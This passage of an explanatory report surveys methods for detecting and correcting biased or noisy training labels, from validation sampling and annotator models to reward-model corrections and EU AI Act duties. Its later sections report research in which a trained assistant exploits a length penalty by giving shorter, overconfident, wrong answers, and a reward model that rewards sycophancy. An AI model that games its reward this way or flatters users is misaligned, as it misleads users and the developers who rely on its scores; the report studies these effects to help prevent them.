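| Correction with rates from randomly chosen posts | 0.14% | 1.35% |
| Correction with rates weighted by views | 0.46% | 1.00% |

The ordinary validation sample barely improves the estimate, even though it is large enough and correctly labelled, because it counts a post with ten views as heavily as one with a million. Dobi and colleagues recommend choosing the validation posts with the same random procedure and weights as the main sample. Similarly, a home-repair inspector who visited only volunteers might underestimate how often other customers overlook faults.

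False positives matter most when violations are rare. If violations account for 0.1 per cent of views, a model that detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of other views will give an estimate of 0.19 per cent, almost twice the true figure. Estimating such a small false-positive rate, *f*, requires experts to check many posts that do not break the policy. Pinterest therefore normally reports the uncorrected figure and corrects it only when *f* exceeds about a tenth of the measured share, or when the model's bias is nearly as large as the changes the company wants to detect.

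Error rates also need updating whenever the labelling model changes. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6 detected 14 percentage points fewer of the violations than a single human reviewer did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 4 points more. An engineer who switched models but kept the old error rates would mistake the difference in detection for a change in what users saw.

A validation sample also affects the cut-off that builders choose for a model. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), researchers added biased labels to breast X-rays from one manufacturer's machines at a time. They then set the cut-off so that 10 per cent of all negative cases in a validation set counted as positive. The model's accuracy on each manufacturer's images depended on whether that validation set had clean or biased labels.

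### Several labels for each item

Where inspections are impossible or too expensive, an employer can collect several labels for each item and estimate how reliable each annotator is from the pattern of agreement. The best-known method comes from the statisticians Dawid and Skene (1979). As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains, it estimates the true labels together with each annotator's *confusion matrix*, a table showing how often the annotator gives each answer for each true label. It works as follows:

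1. Take the majority answer as the provisional label for each item.
2. Treat the provisional labels as correct and calculate each annotator's confusion matrix.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to annotators who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three annotators judge a repair from a photograph. One, who is right 95 per cent of the time, calls it faulty, while the other two, who are each right 60 per cent of the time, call it sound. If 80 per cent of repairs are sound, the odds that this one is sound start at 4 to 1. Each "sound" answer multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the "faulty" answer multiplies them by 0.05/0.95. The result is about 0.47 to 1, or a 32 per cent chance that the repair is sound. The method therefore gives the reliable annotator's answer more weight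 than the other two answers combined.

Three is also the smallest number of annotators that can work in general. Two annotators who each answer "sound" or "faulty" can produce four combinations of answers. The shares of these combinations add up to 100 per cent, so they provide only three independent numbers, too few to determine five unknowns: the true share of sound work and two error rates for each annotator. A third annotator raises both counts to seven. *InstanT* (2023) proves a version of this result for error rates that vary from item to item, requiring three "informative" labels per item. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) argues that this requirement is too optimistic, partly because it is unclear whether three labels suffice when two annotators have the same error rates.

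Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographed repairs have a visible fault and another 100 have a fault hidden behind the wall. Annotators notice 90 per cent of the visible faults. Repairs with hidden faults look identical to sound ones, so annotators call 5 per cent of each group faulty. The method cannot separate these two groups, so it estimates that 10 per cent of repairs are faulty instead of 20. It also estimates that annotators find 90 per cent of all faults, when they find fewer than half.

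Panels of language models have a similar weakness. *CARE* (2026) notes that the usual methods for combining labels do not account for influences the models share, such as a preference for long or formal answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models with correlated errors can provide about as much information as two independent ones. The earlier formula for correlated ratings gives this result when the correlation between any two models' errors is about 0.44.

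*CARE* tries to estimate the shared influences along with the true labels. As new judgements arrive, *JABER* (2026) continues to consider both the possibility that the labellers agree because the label is right and the possibility that they agree because they share a bias. Such methods can avoid false confidence, but the photographs still contain no evidence about the hidden faults, so somebody has to open the wall to check for them.

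### Training with known error rates

Engineers who know how often customers make each kind of mistake can use the rates during training, so that the model learns the true pattern directly. They first arrange the rates in a *noise matrix*, also called a transition matrix. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) defines each entry as the probability that an item with a given true label receives a given recorded label. For case (b), the matrix is:

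| | Recorded as "good" | Recorded as "not good" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Truly bad | 0.60 | 0.40 |

One approach is to pass each prediction through the matrix before comparing it with the customers' ratings. If the model gives a job a 70 per cent chance of being good, customers should rate such jobs as good 84.5 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60). Training adjusts the model until the converted predictions match the ratings. The platform then uses the model's unconverted predictions.

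The method of Natarajan and colleagues, mentioned earlier, instead changes the *loss*, the number that measures how badly a prediction misses a label. Let *L*(good) be the loss if the correct label is "good", and *L*(bad) the loss if it is "not good". For the matrix above, the corrected losses are:

- for a job recorded as "good": 1.14 × *L*(good) − 0.14 × *L*(bad)
- for a job recorded as "not good": 2.71 × *L*(bad) − 1.71 × *L*(good)

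For a truly good job, customers record "good" 95 per cent of the time and "not good" 5 per cent of the time. Averaging the two corrected losses in these proportions gives *L*(good). For a truly bad job, the average is *L*(bad). Over many examples, training therefore behaves as if the labels were correct. The large positive and negative weights make individual examples more influential, so the model needs more data.

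Both approaches depend on an accurate matrix. Some methods estimate it from *anchor points*, examples whose true label is certain. The platform could look at repairs that later flooded a kitchen and count how many of those customers had given five stars. But customers notice a flood more easily than a loose wire, so these examples would make the ratings look more reliable than they are.

The matrix may also differ from job to job, as it does for visible plumbing and hidden wiring. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, acknowledge that such a matrix cannot be determined from the labels alone. They assume that similar examples have similar error rates, because people tend to confuse similar-looking pictures in the same way. Their method outperformed earlier ones on four data sets with artificial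 errors and two with real errors. The assumption is reasonable for blurred photographs, but two jobs with nearly identical records can have very different error rates if only one has its pipes behind a wall.

### Searching for suspect labels

An audit can also look for individual labels that seem wrong, so that experts can check them. *Confident learning*, which Northcutt and colleagues introduced, looks for labels that a model confidently contradicts:

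1. The engineers divide the data into, say, five parts. They train a model on four and predict the labels of the fifth, then repeat this until every example has a prediction from a model that did not see its label.
2. For each label, they calculate the model's average confidence in that label among the examples that carry it. This average becomes the threshold for a confident prediction.
3. They flag an example if the model confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one.

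Parikh and colleagues adapted this method to the face photographs in which they had shrunk the labelled regions for some of the women. They compared the area of suspected errors in each group and measured whether the labelled regions seemed too large or too small. With no altered labels, the estimated error rate for women was 3.1 per cent. It rose to 9.3 per cent when they altered a quarter of the women's labels and to 15.0 per cent when they altered half, while the rate for men stayed near 3 per cent. The method also correctly showed that the women's regions were too small.

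The signal weakened when all the women's labels were wrong. The measure of direction went from −6.1 per cent with half the labels altered to −2.9 per cent, and the suspected errors became less concentrated among women. Without any correct women's labels to learn from, the model had begun to reproduce the shrunken regions, so it contradicted fewer of the labels. A low count of suspect labels can therefore mean either that the labels are good or that the bias is nearly universal.

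On the home-repair platform, an audit could flag correct labels as errors. Customers record 80 per cent of bad wiring as good, so a model trained on their ratings confidently predicts "good" for most wiring jobs. When a customer finds a loose connection and records "not good", her label contradicts the prediction, so the audit may flag it. If engineers automatically deleted or reversed flagged labels, they would lose some of their best evidence.

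Disagreement can also come from difficult examples. In a collection of skin images, Parikh and colleagues' audit estimated error rates of 27.2 per cent for darker skin and 13.9 per cent for lighter skin before they altered anything. The gap might reflect biased labels, but the lesions may also be harder to outline on darker skin.

*Influence functions* start from the model's mistakes instead. They estimate how much the loss on one test example would change if a particular training example counted for slightly more. Retraining the model for every example would take too long, so the method uses an approximation:

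influence of training example *j* on test example *k* ≈ −∇*L*ₖ · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*ⱼ

Here ∇*L* is the gradient, which measures how the loss on an example changes with each number inside the model. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss curves around the trained model. A positive result means that giving the training example more weight would increase the test error.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested the method on images of handwritten fours and nines. They relabelled a fifth of the nines, about 1,190 images, as fours, then averaged each training image's influence over all the test images the model got wrong. A threshold on this average caught almost 90 per cent of the false labels and only 0.4 per cent of the correct ones, so nearly every flagged label was wrong. On chest X-rays, where they hid a fifth of the recorded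 cases of fluid around the lungs, the false labels again tended to have higher averages.

These conditions were favourable because the researchers chose the false labels at random within one category and the digit test set had correct labels. If the test labels shared the training labels' bias, the method would treat some correct predictions as mistakes and search for the training examples that caused them.

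Parikh and colleagues also tried to correct the bias they had added. Their model learned a separate labelling style for each group, then used the men's style for everyone. This reduced the true accuracy gap from 5.5 to 0.5 points when half the women's labels were altered, and from 21.0 to 8.9 when all of them were. Methods that forced the model to treat the groups alike left the gap at 5.6 to 5.8 points when half the labels were altered. However, the researchers' correction relied on knowing that the men's labels were correct. When the software instead selected the group whose labels were easier to learn as the reference, the gaps were 4.2 points with half the women's labels altered and 16.1 with all of them altered.

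### Modelling how a proxy arises

With proxy labels, the builders may know something about how the true outcome became a record. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) describes a model that includes this process. The model treats the true outcome as an unobserved quantity, and the builders specify how it depends on the facts about a person and how the record depends on the true outcome. They express what they know about the parts that cannot be learned from the data as a *prior*, which is a range of plausible values with a probability for each.

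One of their examples uses a survey that records whether a doctor has diagnosed someone with diabetes, but not whether they have it. The model gives each person an unobserved severity. Someone has diabetes if their severity is above zero, but a doctor diagnoses them only if it exceeds a higher threshold, which is higher still for people without health insurance. The model assumes that nobody receives a false diagnosis.

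Suppose 4.7 per cent of a group of uninsured people have a diagnosis. The table shows the true rate for different thresholds, measured on the model's log-odds scale. It ignores a small term for individual habits.

| Threshold for a diagnosis | True rate of diabetes |
|---|---|
| 0 (every case diagnosed) | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.6% |
| 1.0 | 11.9% |
| 1.5 | 18.2% |

All four rows fit the diagnoses equally well. Mikhaeil and colleagues used public health research on diabetes prevalence to decide which thresholds were plausible. When such research is unavailable, they recommend a *sensitivity analysis*, which repeats the predictions under different assumptions. The uncertainty may not matter if the same people need a blood test under every plausible threshold. If the list of people changes greatly, the proxy is not good enough for choosing whom to test.

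They also return to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' arrest example, in which omitting the neighbourhood could improve predictions of offending. Given enough knowledge of how policing affects arrests, a measurement model can predict offending even better, because it uses the neighbourhood to interpret the arrests instead of leaving it out. This result comes from simulated data, where the researchers knew the true process. In practice, a wrong prior would introduce its own bias, although readers could see the assumption and challenge it. The law may also restrict using facts such as race in the correction.

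### Testing whether a model can replace annotators

Some employers hope to reduce labelling errors, or at least save money, by replacing human annotators with a language model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether to do so. The test needs at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 examples that they have all labelled. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person's labels and the model's labels match those of the remaining annotators. Because a model is cheaper, the employer can allow it to do slightly worse than the person. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators.

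Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten data sets. At least one combination passed on nine of them. Anyone who tries many combinations and keeps the best should confirm the result on new examples, because one combination may pass by luck.

The test shows whether a model is as good as another annotator, not whether the annotators are right. If people judging photographs miss faults behind walls, a model that also misses them can easily pass, while a model that detected them would match the people less well. Calderon and colleagues describe a variation that compares the model with a single expert. For the home-repair platform, that expert could be the inspector.

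### When suppressing one bias encourages another

Correcting a chat assistant's reward model raises an additional problem, because training changes the assistant's answers. A developer might see that the reward model favours long answers and subtract a penalty for length. Suppose a long, cautious and correct answer has a reward of 5 and uses 300 tokens (words or parts of words), while a short, confident and wrong answer has a reward of 4 and uses 100. A penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens lowers the scores to 2 and 3, so training now favours the wrong answer, even though the penalty has reduced length as intended.

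In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed this in a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained it with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, and repeated each version four times.

| | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

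Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline. This comparison cannot separate the accuracy lost to overconfidence from the accuracy lost to having less room to work out an answer.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the shift to a difference between the answers developers use to check a correction and the answers the assistant produces after training. Developers usually measure a bias on a fixed collection of answers. Removing the bias there can still leave the assistant with an incentive to exploit another feature that varies little in the collection. The researchers prove that tests on a fixed collection cannot, in general, distinguish a real improvement from a shift to another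 bias or an overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it.

They also retested a published correction for length bias. The average correlation between reward and length across the set of prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the earlier bias towards long answers. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without encouraging another.

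The researchers recommend training an assistant briefly on the corrected reward, or using that reward to select the assistant's best answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together. The penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues propose would need the same check. A good result would still cover only the features the developer measured.

### Rewards with visible parts

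An ordinary reward model produces one score without showing what contributed to it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) divided the score into parts. They turned Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public description of how its models should behave, into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model scores each answer on the relevant criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. Using 89 of the criteria, they estimated the weights from a language model's rankings of answers.

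The grader scores sycophancy by comparing an answer with new answers generated with the user's opinion removed from the request. When the researchers used rankings by Gemma, one of three models they tested, the weight on sycophancy was positive, so sycophancy was rewarded even though the constitution discourages it. This would have been hard to see in an ordinary reward model, but here they could replace the reward with a penalty. After training with the penalty, all three models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, including for kinds of text that were not in the training data.

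The criteria can also prevent a reward model from learning a bias. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Assistants trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotyped recommendations as the bias in the labels increased, and the effect spread to film recommendations. With the criteria-based reward, the recommendations changed little. One criterion measured whether an answer treated men and women differently, but none recorded which sex it favoured, so the reward model had little way to learn the stereotype.

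The same restriction can exclude something useful. If no criterion covers a behaviour, developers cannot adjust it, and the model may learn it as a substitute for a behaviour they have penalised. In these experiments the models learned from the best of a fixed set of answers, which puts less pressure on the reward than repeated reinforcement learning, so it is still unclear whether the visible weights remain effective under stronger optimisation. A language model also produces the scores, and its biases can affect every part of the sum.

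### Changing how people record labels

All these repairs begin after somebody has recorded the labels. The platform could also change the procedure that produces them.

| Change | Example | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Offer two answers instead of five stars | Customers still cannot see hidden faults |
| Wording | Ask whether the tap has stopped dripping, not whether the visit was good | Some faults have no symptoms |
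| Timing | Ask a month after the repair | Fewer customers may reply |
| Who answers | Send an inspector to randomly chosen jobs | Inspections cost money |
| Records | Store the original answer, its date, the wording and any preselected option | Records help to find errors but do not correct them |

Better label collection also makes later correction more precise. Suppose that asking customers a new question after a month reduces the share of bad jobs they record as good from 60 to 30 per cent, while they still record 95 per cent of good jobs as good. The divisor in the Rogan-Gladen formula rises from 0.35 to 0.65, so an error of 1 percentage point in the recorded share shifts the corrected share by 1.5 points instead of 2.9. If the sampling variance per rating stayed the same, the platform would need less than a third as many ratings to achieve the same precision.

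A new form does not correct the ten years of ratings already collected. The platform could randomly assign customers to the old or new form for a few months. If it switched everyone at once, it would be hard to tell whether ratings changed because of the new wording or because the quality of the work changed. Comparing the two groups would show how much the wording affects the ratings, and inspecting some jobs from each group would show which form is more accurate. Engineers could then estimate a correction for the old labels, but only if they had kept the original star ratings and a record of which form produced each one.

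For hired annotators, useful records include who gave each label, which version of the instructions they saw and whether the screen suggested an answer. Without these records, later researchers cannot tell whether a rise in "offensive" labels came from different posts, different annotators or a new screen layout.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory for *high-risk* systems, which include certain systems used in employment, education and credit. A model that allocates jobs to tradespeople could be among them. Article 10, as currently published by the European Commission, requires developers to manage their training, validation and testing data in ways that suit the system's purpose. This covers annotation, labelling and developers' assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who labels workmanship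 with star ratings would therefore have to address whether the ratings measure it.

Developers must also examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The article does not require perfect labels or prescribe a method. Ceccon and colleagues criticise the Act for leaving developers unsure how much bias detection is enough. They propose a standard profile of measurements calculated from the data set alone. These measurements could warn of label bias but could not prove it without outside information.

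Checking for bias between groups may require sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, and EU law restricts the use of such data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, moving the exception that allows this use for detecting bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. It also extended the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but only where the processing is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards.

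The duties in Article 10 had been due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments also delayed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. AI systems that serve as safety components in regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.
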